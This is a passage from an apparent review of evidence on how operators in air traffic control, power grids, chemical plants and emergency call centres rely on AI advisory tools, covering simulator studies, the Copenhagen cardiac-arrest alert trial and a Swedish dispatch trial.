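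The main practical drawback of evaluative AI is the effort it requires. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that it demands more thought and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. The study suggests using it for high-stakes decisions when experts have time to explore the options. Miller accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale. A plant engineer with a day to decide whether to open a pump could weigh the evidence for several faults, but a grid operator with ten minutes before a line overloads may be better off with one proposed remedy and a quick way to test it.

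## Simulator studies with working operators

Most of the experiments on confidence displays and explanations used novices, who may know too little about the task to catch a tool's mistakes. In a simulator, researchers can give experienced operators realistic emergencies without endangering anyone, but they have not often done so. Of the 25 recent control-room studies that Mancuso and colleagues examined in depth, only 11 had users assess the tool. Twelve dealt with trust and seven with explainability, compared with 20 that dealt with situational awareness (how well operators understand what is happening and what will happen next).

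Only one of the 25 studies came from air traffic control, perhaps because the reviewers searched for the phrase "control room". Yet some of the most detailed simulator evidence comes from air traffic controllers.

Readers can't learn about calibration from any of these studies unless they know whether the tool was ever wrong. If all its advice is sound, an operator who accepts everything without checking it gets a perfect score. Such a study can show what kind of advice operators accept, but not whether they would notice bad advice.

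### Advice in a controller's own style

Controllers on en-route sectors usually keep aircraft at the same altitude at least five nautical miles apart. When two aircraft are on course to pass closer than that, the controller can turn either one, to either side, early or late. Many of these solutions are safe, so controllers develop their own preferences. Researchers use "strategic conformance" to mean how closely a tool's way of solving a problem matches its user's.

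The European project MAHALO tested whether conformance and explanations affect how controllers respond to advice. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) describes simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. The researchers excluded two controllers because of faulty data, leaving 32 in the analysis. Controllers in Italy averaged 21 years' experience, and those in Sweden about 17.

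Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that handled routine traffic and recommended a turn when two aircraft were in conflict. The software gave three kinds of advice. Personal advice imitated the controller's own earlier solutions. Group advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions. Optimised advice came from a model trained by trial and error, without regard to controllers' habits, to keep aircraft apart with little detour.

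The researchers had also planned to train a network for each controller, but they had too little data, so they wrote the personal advice themselves after looking for consistent patterns in each controller's solutions. The results for personal advice therefore show how controllers respond to a familiar style, but not whether a trained model can reproduce that style.

The screen showed one of three levels of detail. At the lowest level, controllers saw only a line for the recommended heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The highest level also gave a written explanation, including how far apart the aircraft would pass. Each controller worked with all nine combinations of advice and detail in two traffic scenarios, for 18 runs in total.

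The researchers recorded whether controllers accepted or changed the advice, how long they took, and how much their final separation differed from the recommended one. Controllers also rated their agreement with the advice, its similarity to their own solution, their understanding of it, and their workload. None of these measures was a trust questionnaire. In Italy, controllers could change the advice in several ways but had no button for rejecting it.

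Conformance affected the controllers' responses, but in different directions:

| Site and scenario | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised | Personal and group |
| Italy, B | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| Sweden, A | Personal and optimised | Group |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group | Optimised |

In the first Italian scenario, controllers changed the separation by an average of 0.5 nautical miles when the advice was optimised and 1.6 when it was personal. In the first Swedish scenario, controllers changed it by an average of 2.0 miles for optimised advice, 0.7 for personal advice and 1.5 for group advice, although they had said they agreed with the optimised advice more than with the group advice.

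The labels "personal" and "optimised" explain some of the confusion. The personal advice for each conflict rested on only six earlier solutions, and most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it and how much room they left. In the first Italian scenario, controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice. The optimised advice in Italy also came early and left about seven miles between the aircraft, while in Sweden it came late and left more than ten. The results may therefore have differed more because of the advice than because of the country.

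An earlier project, MUFASA, tested conformance more cleanly. The researchers recorded controllers' solutions, disguised the traffic so that the controllers would not recognise it, and then presented the same solutions as advice from automation. The test used no machine learning. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports that the 16 professional controllers accepted matching advice more often than other advice, agreed with it more and responded to it faster.

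In TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, controllers rejected 24 percent of their own solutions (61 of 256) when these were presented as automated advice. A controller with several good options may simply choose a different one on another day, so the rejections don't necessarily show prejudice against automation.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, tested how consistently five experienced Swedish controllers and nine trainees resolved conflicts. Each participant solved the same conflict four times, with other traffic scenarios in between to hide the repetition. Ten of the 14 were consistent all four times by at least one of the researchers' definitions, such as always turning an aircraft to the right. Only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. A tool that learns a controller's general habit could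 therefore recommend a turn the controller would not have chosen that day.

The follow-up also tested whether controllers were biased against machines. In one session the researchers told the experienced group that the advice came from a controller, and in another that it came from automation. On questionnaires, participants viewed the human source more favourably. But some data from one of the five controllers was lost, so this is little more than a pilot study. The effect of conformance in the simulations was small.

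None of these studies tests calibration. In the follow-up, the researchers told participants that the advice would always solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way. The MAHALO paper describes no advice that would have left aircraft too close together. *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's summary of the project on CORDIS, discusses poorly working automation only as a thought experiment.

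This gap matters for conformance in particular, because a familiar solution can be unsafe. Suppose a controller usually solves a crossing conflict by turning one aircraft right, behind the other. Today a third aircraft is in the way, and a tool that has learned the habit recommends the usual turn. A controller who judges advice by whether it looks familiar would respond differently from one who judges whether it is safe:

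| Advice | Judged by safety | Judged by familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and familiar | Accept | Accept |
| Safe but unfamiliar | Accept | Reject |
| Unsafe but familiar | Reject | Accept |
| Unsafe and unfamiliar | Reject | Reject |

MAHALO and the MUFASA follow-up provide some evidence that controllers prefer familiar advice, but they covered only the first two rows, and the danger is in the third. A tool that imitates its user also gives a poor second opinion, because its agreement may only mean that it has copied the user's mistake.

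Personalised advice helps controllers if it saves them the work of comparing two plans. CORDIS notes that a controller with an advisory tool has to solve the conflict, process the advice and compare it with their own strategy. It also warns that advice can steer controllers towards one kind of solution. MAHALO's software always turned one aircraft, although some controllers prefer to turn both slightly.

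### More detail and less agreement

The MAHALO researchers expected controllers to respond better to advice with more explanation. The amount of detail had no significant overall effect on any measure, and responses tended to be worse with more detail. In the second Italian scenario, for example, agreement with personal and optimised advice fell as the screen showed more detail, though agreement with group advice rose.

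Westin and colleagues think the detail let controllers see when the advice did not suit them. A line on the screen shows where an aircraft should turn, but a written figure clearly shows that the advice is based on a separation of seven miles when the controller would prefer ten. To explore this, the researchers split the controllers at each site into two halves by how close their usual separation was to that of the optimised advice. In the second Italian scenario, with the most detail on the screen, the typical controller in the closer half left the recommended separation unchanged, while the typical controller in the other half changed it by 2.6 miles.

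The pattern is suggestive but not firm. Seven measures, four scenarios and three levels of detail give 84 comparisons between the halves, of which about four would be significant by chance. Eleven were significant, and in ten of those the closer half responded more favourably. However, the measures overlap, because someone who agrees with advice will usually also change it less. The researchers also split the controllers this way only after noticing that the controllers' preferences fell into two clusters.

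If the interpretation is right, lower agreement could be a success. Westin and colleagues argue that transparency should help controllers decide whether advice suits the situation, and that better understanding need not increase acceptance. A designer who judged the explanations by acceptance alone would have removed information that controllers were using. But the simulations included no unsafe advice, so controllers could use this information only to enforce their preferences, and the results do not show that they would also use it to catch an error.

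Experienced controllers in another project wanted little explanation. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, tested three displays on 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions and keeps mostly the best. It had not learned from past traffic.

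The plainest display showed the recommended paths and the instructions to give each aircraft. The second added a heat map of the safe and dangerous paths the algorithm had explored. The third used a storyboard to show the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and what to do if the controller waited too long. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the advice for up to a minute, and then drew the solution they would use.

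All 11 experts preferred the plain display, as did six of the students. The main reason the experts gave was that it let them decide faster. Overall, participants also said they understood the advice better with the plain display than with the storyboard, although the storyboard contained more explanation. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays, but students trusted the advice more than experts did.

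Experts tended to work out their own solution and expect the tool to improve on it. Students weighed their own solution and the tool's more equally, and were more likely to doubt themselves when the two disagreed. This could make students more vulnerable to wrong advice, but the experiment did not test that because the scenarios varied in difficulty, not in whether the advice was sound. Experts might equally have rejected advice that was better than their own solution.

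Some experts were cautious because a controller who carries out someone else's plan may not know how to recover if it goes wrong, a concern that has little to do with accuracy. Controllers were more open to help with complex conflicts or under a heavy workload, and most thought the advice was useless for conflicts between only two aircraft. MAHALO's simulations included only two-aircraft conflicts, so they may have tested controllers in the situations where they needed help least.

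Spanish controllers in the TAPAS project also cared more about whether the tool worked than about its explanations. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes two prototypes that had learned from past traffic. Staff of the Spanish air navigation company ENAIRE tried each in three days of simulation.

The first prototype planned traffic flows a day ahead, delaying flights on the ground when too many would enter a sector at once. It explained each flight's delay with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that imitated the model's choices. Staff found some of the explanations useful but said they would not consult most of them during operations. They wanted to see each plan's effects, such as how much delay it saved and how many flights it changed. They already relied on CASA, an algorithm that allocates delays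 without explaining them, and trusted it because it solved the problem.

The second prototype checked for conflicts in the next ten minutes and recommended changes of course, altitude or speed. The controllers wanted to see one solution by default, with others available on request. Some of the advice violated basic limits, such as how high an aircraft could fly. But controllers tended to accept advice that solved the conflict, even when they would have solved it differently. This suggests that they don't accept only advice that matches their own style, although TAPAS, unlike MAHALO, did not vary how closely the advice matched it.

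In some TAPAS runs, the conflict software carried out its own solutions while the controller monitored it, and the researchers made it malfunction. The controllers noticed every malfunction and took over. Valle and colleagues expected this because the controllers were well trained. They do not report how many controllers took part or how many failures the controllers faced. Even if there were ten failures, a perfect record would be compatible with an underlying miss rate of up to 26 percent.

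It is also easier to notice that automation has stopped working than to reject a plausible recommendation. If the software stops resolving conflicts, controllers can see aircraft continue towards each other on the radar, but a bad recommendation may look reasonable until the aircraft has turned. The controllers also worried that years of monitoring would erode the skill they needed to take over. Three days of simulation could not test this.

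### One engineer and seven grid scenarios

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States tested a tool whose advice was often poor, and their one participant mostly disregarded it. The tool, ACAT, used a neural network to help with contingency analysis, in which operators work out what would happen if the grid lost any single line, transformer or other piece of equipment, and how to prevent the damage. ACAT was an early prototype trained on simulations of one standard test grid with a fixed layout.

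Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, ran their study in a replica of a grid control room. The participant spent a day learning the grid and the software, then solved each of seven scenarios with and without the tool, on different days. He could test a solution on one console before carrying it out on another. The researchers recorded his actions and heart rate, and after each run he filled in questionnaires on workload and trust.

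The study in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) relied on a research engineer rather than a serving operator. He had a doctorate in power systems, had worked for several utilities and knew real-time control rooms. Working operators were hard to get, partly because of the pandemic.

The trust questionnaire was a version of Madsen and Gregor's, with a scale from 1 to 5. In five of the seven scenarios, the participant's average ratings were between 1.7 and 2.3 for the tool and between 3.0 and 3.3 for his ordinary operating procedures. In the first scenario after training, however, he rated the tool about as reliable, competent and understandable as the procedures, but those ratings dropped quickly in the next few runs and stayed low.

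The interviews are more informative than the ratings. ACAT identified places on the grid by number, while operators know substations by name, so the participant had to translate each recommendation before he could use it. ACAT also too often recommended cutting off customers, which operators treat as a last resort, and he found solutions that did not require it. It never recommended switching lines or starting idle power stations, which are common remedies. He said interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem without it.

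Explaining the neural network would not have fixed these problems. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that more transparency may not be enough to build trust and that developers also have to improve the advice. Some fixes would be simple, such as a list that matches numbers to names, which would save operators time in every emergency regardless of the model's accuracy.

The performance results are harder to interpret. The participant took longer with the tool in four of the seven scenarios, but in three of those four he used the tool first and faced the same problem without it the next day. Practice could explain why he was faster the second time. In the fourth, he first solved the problem without the tool in about eight minutes, then took 15 minutes with it, some of which he spent checking the recommendation.

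That slower solution also required less change to the grid, as measured by a penalty score (182 with the tool and 369 without it). Wenskovitch and colleagues take this as evidence that the tool helped even though the participant did not trust it. But practice may explain some of the difference, because he had already seen the problem when he used the tool, and his score without the tool improved to 285 when he later solved it again. In another scenario, his score was better with the tool (491 compared with 568) even though he had used the tool first. Practice cannot explain that result, but it could be due to chance because it comes from one person and one run of each kind.

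In one scenario, the participant made a mistake that no measure of reliance would detect. With the tool available, he found a solution on the test console that removed every violation of the grid's limits. When he carried it out, he skipped one step he was confident he did not need, and a violation remained.

Unlike the controllers in MAHALO, this participant had good reason to reject some of the advice. But the researchers did not score each recommendation independently, so nobody can count how often he was right. Refusing to cut off customers when another remedy works looks like good judgement. Ignoring a useful recommendation because it uses unfamiliar numbers would be under-reliance, or perhaps a sensible response to a badly designed screen.

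A single participant is enough to find a usability problem. If one experienced engineer cannot quickly read the recommendations, others will probably struggle too. But estimating how operators in general would behave requires more participants. Even if researchers had picked the participant at random, his disregard of the tool would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that at least 5 percent of operators would do the same. He also felt that he had seen too little of ACAT to judge its reliability, so his low ratings may partly reflect inexperience with it.

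### Chemical and nuclear plants

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, had many more participants, but few were operators. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering and with an average age of 25, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. The participants knew more about the process than the online workers in many experiments on AI advice, but had not spent years in a control room.

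The researchers divided the participants into four equal groups and gave each group more help than the last. The first had an ordinary alarm system and procedures on paper. The second also had a system that filtered out less important alarms, and the third could also read the procedures on the screen. The fourth had all of this and an AI support system that detected faults early, described their likely consequences and listed the steps to take. These steps resembled the written procedure but were much shorter and fitted to the current situation.

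Each participant faced three faults. The first stopped automatic pressure control in a methanol tank. In the second, the tank's main nitrogen supply failed and the participant had to switch to a slow backup. The third was a cooling fault that threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. Participants had to keep the plant running for 18 minutes until a worker outside could repair it.

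On the first two faults, users of the AI system reacted and recovered faster and had fewer alarms than the group that had on-screen procedures but no AI. They also set the controls more accurately on the second fault. But on the third and hardest fault, the only significant difference was that they acknowledged more alarms.

The AI system did not significantly reduce the share of participants who failed in any scenario. With only 21 people left in each of these two groups after exclusions, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. For example, the difference would not be statistically significant if ten people failed without the AI and five failed with it. Advice could also help less with the third fault, because nobody in the control room could repair its cause.

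Filtering the alarms, a much simpler measure, did significantly reduce failures on the hardest fault. People with filtered alarms also kept the reactor stable for longer, although they set the controls less accurately than people without them. Improving the alarm system may therefore help operators through a flood of alarms more than adding a recommendation would. The reduction in failures was one result among many comparisons, so it needs to be replicated.

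Amazu and colleagues describe no cases in which the AI system gave wrong advice. Their experiment is a good test of how much correct advice helps, which the air traffic studies mostly did not measure, but it cannot show what would have happened if the system had named the wrong fault. Operators who acted at once on a wrong diagnosis would have done harm, but their short reaction times would still have counted as good performance.

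The experiment's behavioural measures could still be useful for studying reliance. The researchers used records that a plant's control system can already keep, such as how quickly people acted, how many screens they opened and which alarms they acknowledged. Eye trackers provide more detail about attention, but operators are unlikely to wear them on every shift. These measures may not show whether operators absorb what they see, since students in the AutoCAMS experiments opened the right readings and still failed to take them in.

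The review by Mancuso and colleagues lists three nuclear plant studies that dealt with trust. In one, Hanna, Son and Dinh tested an advisory system on the Three Mile Island accident scenario. The system applies explicit logical rules, so operators can audit each step, which a neural network does not allow. This kind of test shows whether software can handle a known accident, but not how operators would respond to its advice.

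Research on language models in nuclear plants was at an earlier stage in mid-2025. Yamani and colleagues wrote then that no one had yet studied the particular risks of operating a plant in relation to trust in these models. Their review found 41 relevant human-factors papers, only five of which dealt with operators' skill. The team was extending its experiments, which include eye tracking, to compare university students with employees of Idaho National Laboratory.

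The evidence conflicts on how expertise relates to trust in AI. Yamani and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which task expertise and understanding of an AI system both predicted trust in it, and they infer that experience with AI tends to raise trust. In the experiment by Hurter and colleagues, experts trusted the advice less than students did. Both could be true if experience with AI makes people more comfortable with it, while skill at the task makes their own judgment a better alternative to its advice.

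### Adding wrong advice to a simulator

To test calibration, researchers would have to include wrong recommendations that an operator could detect. In air traffic control, a recommended turn might solve one conflict but create another three minutes later. On a power grid, the tool might relieve one line by overloading another that is visible in the simulator. The errors should resemble those the real tool makes, because operators may spot an absurd recommendation but still accept a plausible but wrong one.

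The main obstacle is the shortage of operators. Suppose 32 controllers, as many as MAHALO analysed, each receive one piece of wrong advice near the end of a session, and eight follow it. The estimated rate of over-reliance is 25 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 43 percent. Comparing two displays requires even more operators. If an explanation reduced over-reliance from 40 to 20 percent, researchers would need about 80 operators in each of two separate groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

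Researchers could get more data by giving each operator many wrong recommendations, but that would make the tool seem worse than it is and put operators on guard. A few wrong recommendations among many sound ones would be a reasonable compromise. Researchers could also show both displays to the same operators, as MAHALO did, which needs fewer people. The order of the displays would then matter, because someone who has caught one error may check more carefully afterwards, as the students in the AutoCAMS experiments did.

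Control rooms that already use simulators for refresher training could collect this evidence over time. An instructor could add one wrong recommendation to each operator's session, record whether the operator followed it, and discuss it afterwards. With 200 operators and the same 25 percent rate, the confidence interval would narrow to between about 19 and 32 percent. Operators would also get practice with the tool's failures, but they would soon expect a wrong recommendation in every session, so some sessions should contain only sound advice.

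Even in a well-designed simulator study, controllers cannot endanger anyone by accepting a doubtful turn or delay passengers by rejecting good advice. Yamani and colleagues describe experiments in which higher risk made people more accurate because they spent longer verifying the automation's answers, and others in which it made people use automation less. Researchers can reproduce the screens, traffic and time pressure, but they can only guess how real danger would change an operator's willingness to check the advice.

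## A randomised trial in an emergency call centre

Researchers in Copenhagen have tested an advisory tool on real emergency calls, with the dispatchers who normally take them. The tool analyses calls to the emergency number 112 and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. The dispatcher can then tell the caller how to give chest compressions (CPR) while an ambulance is on its way. A patient's chance of survival falls by about 10 percent for every minute without resuscitation, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), an assessment made jointly with the tool's owner.

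Cardiac arrests are easy to miss by phone. The caller is never the patient, and many patients keep gasping for a while, which callers mistake for breathing. Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024) reviewed 62 studies in *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* and found that this gasping was the most frequently reported obstacle. They cite an earlier review in which dispatchers recognised 79 percent of arrests, with results ranging from 46 to 98 percent.

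The Copenhagen tool turns speech into text with a neural network. Every second, a classifier uses everything said so far to estimate the probability of a cardiac arrest, and an alert appears if the estimate passes a threshold. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues first tested the tool on 108,607 recorded calls from 2014, 918 of them about cardiac arrests, in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest in emergency calls* (2019). The model detected 84.1 percent of the arrests, compared with 72.5 percent for the dispatchers who had taken the calls, and its median time to recognition was 44 seconds, compared with their 54. Because the calls were recordings, the study could not test how dispatchers would respond to an alert.

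### Showing or hiding the alert

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues ran the live trial from September 2018 to December 2019 and reported it in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021). The model processed 169,049 calls, about three-quarters of those received, because its servers were too small and sometimes went down. In 5,242 calls where the model suspected an arrest, the software randomly showed or hid the alert. The same dispatchers handled both kinds of call, and a dispatcher who saw no alert could not tell whether the software had hidden one.

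The researchers then looked for each patient in the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry. They excluded calls without a confirmed arrest and about 300 others, such as repeat calls and cases where someone had started CPR before calling. That left 654 arrests:

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
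| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For recognition, the paper reports p = 0.15, although a standard test on the counts gives about 0.23. The alert did not speed up recognition. On average, dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when alerts were hidden.

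The alert may still have helped, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in recognition runs from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7. If the observed gain of 2.6 points were real, dispatchers would miss about a quarter fewer of these arrests. But a trial would need about 3,500 confirmed arrests to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain that small. Collecting that many would take seven years at the Copenhagen trial's pace.

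Across all the calls it processed, which included 1,110 arrests, the model detected more arrests than the dispatchers but also raised many more false alarms:

| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The model's sensitivity and specificity in service were almost the same as on the 2014 recordings. But 2,122 of the 2,581 calls (82 percent) in the group with visible alerts were not confirmed cardiac arrests.

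### Whether dispatchers ignored the alert

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and said that in hindsight the dispatchers should have had more training. Before the trial, dispatchers had a one-hour session at a staff meeting and a month of practice with the alerts. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, go further and write that dispatchers rarely acted adequately on the alerts, perhaps because they did not trust them.

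The published figures do not establish this, because the researchers recorded both heeded and ignored alerts but did not report the number of each. Dispatchers recognised the arrest in 93 percent of the 318 cases where a visible alert was correct, so they rejected or overlooked at most 22 of those alerts. But in most of these cases they were not complying with the alert, since they recognised nearly as many arrests when it was hidden.

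The false alerts would be a better test. If dispatchers followed the tool, they should have sent a full cardiac arrest response more often when a false alert was visible than when it was hidden. The trial randomised more than 4,000 false alerts, enough to detect a modest effect, but the paper reports dispatchers' responses to them only for the two groups combined.

The trial also left the alerts little room to improve recognition. The researchers had planned it to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, based on the model's advantage over dispatchers in the 2019 study. That advantage applied to all arrests, whereas the trial included only those the model had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 90.5 percent of these without seeing the alert, so even perfect compliance could have added only 9.5 points. Dispatchers missed about 250 arrests in all, but only 54 of those were in the trial's main analysis.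 According to Zicari and colleagues, the model and the dispatchers tended to miss the same patients.

Individual dispatchers would have seen little benefit from the alerts. The centre had about 65 dispatchers, so each saw an average of 40 alerts in 16 months, about 33 of them false. They would have recognised most of the real arrests anyway. Judging by the calls with hidden alerts, only about 30 of the 2,581 visible alerts, or one in 85, identified an arrest that the dispatcher would otherwise have missed. An average dispatcher would receive one such alert about every three years, and might not learn that it had been correct, because ambulance crews had no structured way to report back.

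Zicari and colleagues suggest that the many false alerts may have caused alert fatigue, which would fit the cry-wolf effect in laboratory experiments. But with only two or three alerts a month, it seems more likely that dispatchers gave the alerts little weight because most were wrong.

The alert also gave no reason or confidence figure, so a dispatcher who disagreed with it could not see which words had triggered it. Amann and colleagues suggest highlighting those words, which might help if the dispatcher had missed a caller's mention of blue lips. Nobody tested this in the trial, and in most experiments on other tasks, explanations have not helped people tell good advice from bad.

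Accounts differ on what dispatchers were supposed to do after an alert. Blomberg and colleagues write that dispatchers who heeded it were to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately. In the other two accounts, dispatchers were to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. Asking again takes only seconds, but a caller who has mistaken gasping for breathing will probably give the same wrong answer. A dispatcher who followed this protocol could therefore dismiss a correct alert and miss the arrest.

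Finally, the design could have masked some of the benefit. If alerts taught dispatchers to notice signs of an arrest, dispatchers would also have done better on calls where the alert was hidden, and the difference between the groups would have shrunk.

### What obeying every alert would cost

If dispatchers had treated every alert in both groups as a cardiac arrest, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and recognised arrests about 20 seconds sooner on average. They would also have treated 4,283 false alerts as arrests. Dispatchers had already sent a full response to about two-thirds of these, so acting on every alert would have added 1,519 full responses. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that this would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7 percent, from 56,449 to 57,968.

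That is 28 extra responses for each extra arrest recognised, or about three extra responses a day to recognise one more arrest every nine days. The ratio is much worse than one would expect from the tool's positive predictive value, because obeying an alert changes the response only when the dispatcher would have done something else. In those cases, the alert was right only about 3.4 percent of the time. Obeying every alert would be worthwhile if missing an arrest did more than 28 times as much harm as an unnecessary full response.

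Recognising a cardiac arrest can save a life but usually does not, since fewer than one patient in ten survives. If recognition raises the chance of survival by 5 percentage points, recognising the 54 extra arrests would mean two or three more survivors, with roughly 560 extra full responses for each survivor. A health service might well accept that if it had ambulances to spare, but not if other patients were waiting for them. A full response also includes a vehicle staffed by a doctor, and the 2.7 percent increase does not show how much busier the doctors would be. Some callers would also give chest compressions to people who did not need them, which can break ribs.

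Dispatchers can act on some alerts and reject others. If they could reject even half of the false alerts without losing the extra arrests, the number of responses for each extra arrest would fall to 14. The trial did not measure how well they could do this.

### What the live trial added and left out

A simulator cannot easily reproduce the rarity of cardiac arrests. About one call in 150 concerned an arrest, and a Copenhagen dispatcher handles 10 to 20 arrests a year. A simulation with the same proportion would need days of calls to include a few. In the live trial, dispatchers answered real calls, and the tool's mistakes were real and occurred at their natural rate. Because the software randomised individual calls, differences between dispatchers or between busy and quiet shifts are unlikely to explain the result.

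The researchers reported no measure of the dispatchers' trust, so a lack of trust is only a possible explanation. They also did not study survival, which they told Zicari and colleagues would have required several centres or about eight years. They chose not to compare individual dispatchers, partly to avoid jeopardising their cooperation.

The trial also could not measure whether dispatchers relied on the model to alert them to every cardiac arrest, because the software randomised only flagged calls and no group worked entirely without the tool. The model raised no alert for 15 percent of arrests, and a dispatcher who was reassured by the lack of an alert might have been slower to suspect one. During the trial, dispatchers had good reason not to be reassured, since the software hid half of the alerts and was often down. They had less reason for caution once the tool entered routine use in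 autumn 2020, before the trial's results appeared in January 2021.

### Later evidence and a second trial

Researchers have since published little evidence from live use. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two were randomised trials, including the one in Copenhagen. Eleven developed models and tested them on past data, but none of those tested its model on independent data from elsewhere. Lee and colleagues consider AI far from routine use in emergency dispatch.

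Two of the studies examined how well machine-learning models detected cardiac arrests in emergency calls. In the study by Byrsell and colleagues, the model detected 86 percent of arrests, in a median of 72 seconds compared with 94 for dispatchers. *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the Copenhagen model's errors. Lee and colleagues report that the arrests the model missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing, or language barriers. These can mislead a dispatcher too, which limits how much the tool can add.

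In the second randomised trial, in Sweden, dispatchers usually followed the tool. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied cases in which several patients with less urgent problems were waiting and one ambulance became free. The dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button to compare them. In a random half of cases, the software then marked the patient with the highest predicted risk, in red for high confidence and orange for low.

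The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient with the worst early warning score, a score based on the crew's first measurements of vital signs. Across 1,245 decisions, dispatchers were right 68.3 percent of the time with the advice and 62.5 percent without it. Random choices would have been right 55.7 percent of the time.

Unlike the Copenhagen researchers, Spangler and colleagues reported how often dispatchers followed the tool. They chose its preferred patient 80.9 percent of the time when they could see the advice and 54.0 percent when they could not. The colour made almost no difference to this:

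| Confidence shown | Dispatchers followed the tool | Tool's choice was correct |
|---|---|---|
| High (red) | 81.7% | 78.5% |
| Low (orange) | 80.3% | 67.4% |

Dispatchers' reliance on the tool therefore did not track its accuracy from case to case, but this had little effect on the number of correct choices. Even the low-confidence advice was right more often than dispatchers were without help. Following every recommendation would have produced 72.2 percent correct choices, and leaving the low-confidence cases to the dispatchers would have produced about the same. Overrides had a larger effect. Dispatchers rejected the advice about 126 times and made about 26 fewer correct choices than if they had always accepted it.

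The evidence that the advice improved decisions is fragile (p = 0.047). The researchers stopped before reaching their planned sample, and they found that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs could make the result no longer statistically significant. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias, compared with "some concerns" for the Copenhagen trial. Some dispatchers also seem to have repeated the comparison when the software gave them no advice, which weakens the trial but suggests that they wanted the advice.

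The Swedish tool's advice was easier to follow for reasons unrelated to trust. Dispatchers asked for it when they had to choose between patients, and they would send one ambulance whichever patient they chose. In Copenhagen, the alert interrupted a call, and acting on it could require an extra ambulance and a doctor.

The Swedish trial also lasted nearly four years, far longer than any laboratory experiment on trust. The researchers found no significant change in how often dispatchers followed the tool, but they could not rule out a decline. Their best estimate was that the odds of following it fell by 2 percent a month, which would more than halve them over the trial.

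## Evidence from working control rooms

Randomised trials in live operation are rare, so most evidence from working control rooms comes from user evaluations, surveys, alert logs and accident reports. These sources involve real operators and real consequences, but nobody controlled when the tools were wrong. The logs and accident reports concern conventional automation, because few control rooms have used machine-learning tools for long.

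### GridOptions in the Netherlands

TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany, uses a tool called GridOptions in its control room. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room.

GridOptions looks for congestion in the next 24 hours and proposes ways to prevent it. An operator chooses a day and a forecast, and a table shows the hours when lines or other equipment would be overloaded under the current plan. The operator can then add the tool's alternative strategies to the table, compare how heavily each would load the equipment, and open a drawing of a substation to see which switches to change. The operator makes every decision and arranges the switching.

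To find the strategies, the software uses quality-diversity optimisation. A search of this type looks for solutions that are good but differ from one another, instead of a single best one. It might sort strategies by which substations they change, for example, and keep the best of each kind. The result could look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Strategy | Switching actions | Highest loading, as forecast | Highest loading if flows are 5% above forecast |
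|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the plan | 0 | 112% | 118% |
| A | 1 | 99% | 104% |
| B | 2 | 93% | 98% |
| C | 4 | 84% | 88% |

Strategy A is the simplest, but an operator who knows that the wind forecast is often too low might choose B. This makes GridOptions a form of evaluative AI. However, all its options depend on the same forecast. If flows were 20 percent higher than forecast, even strategy C would overload a line, and the operator could not see that from the three options on the screen.

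GridOptions is a borderline case of a learned tool because the search itself is not fitted to past data. Its mistakes probably come more often from a wrong forecast or an outdated model of the grid than from the unfamiliar cases that cause errors in neural networks.

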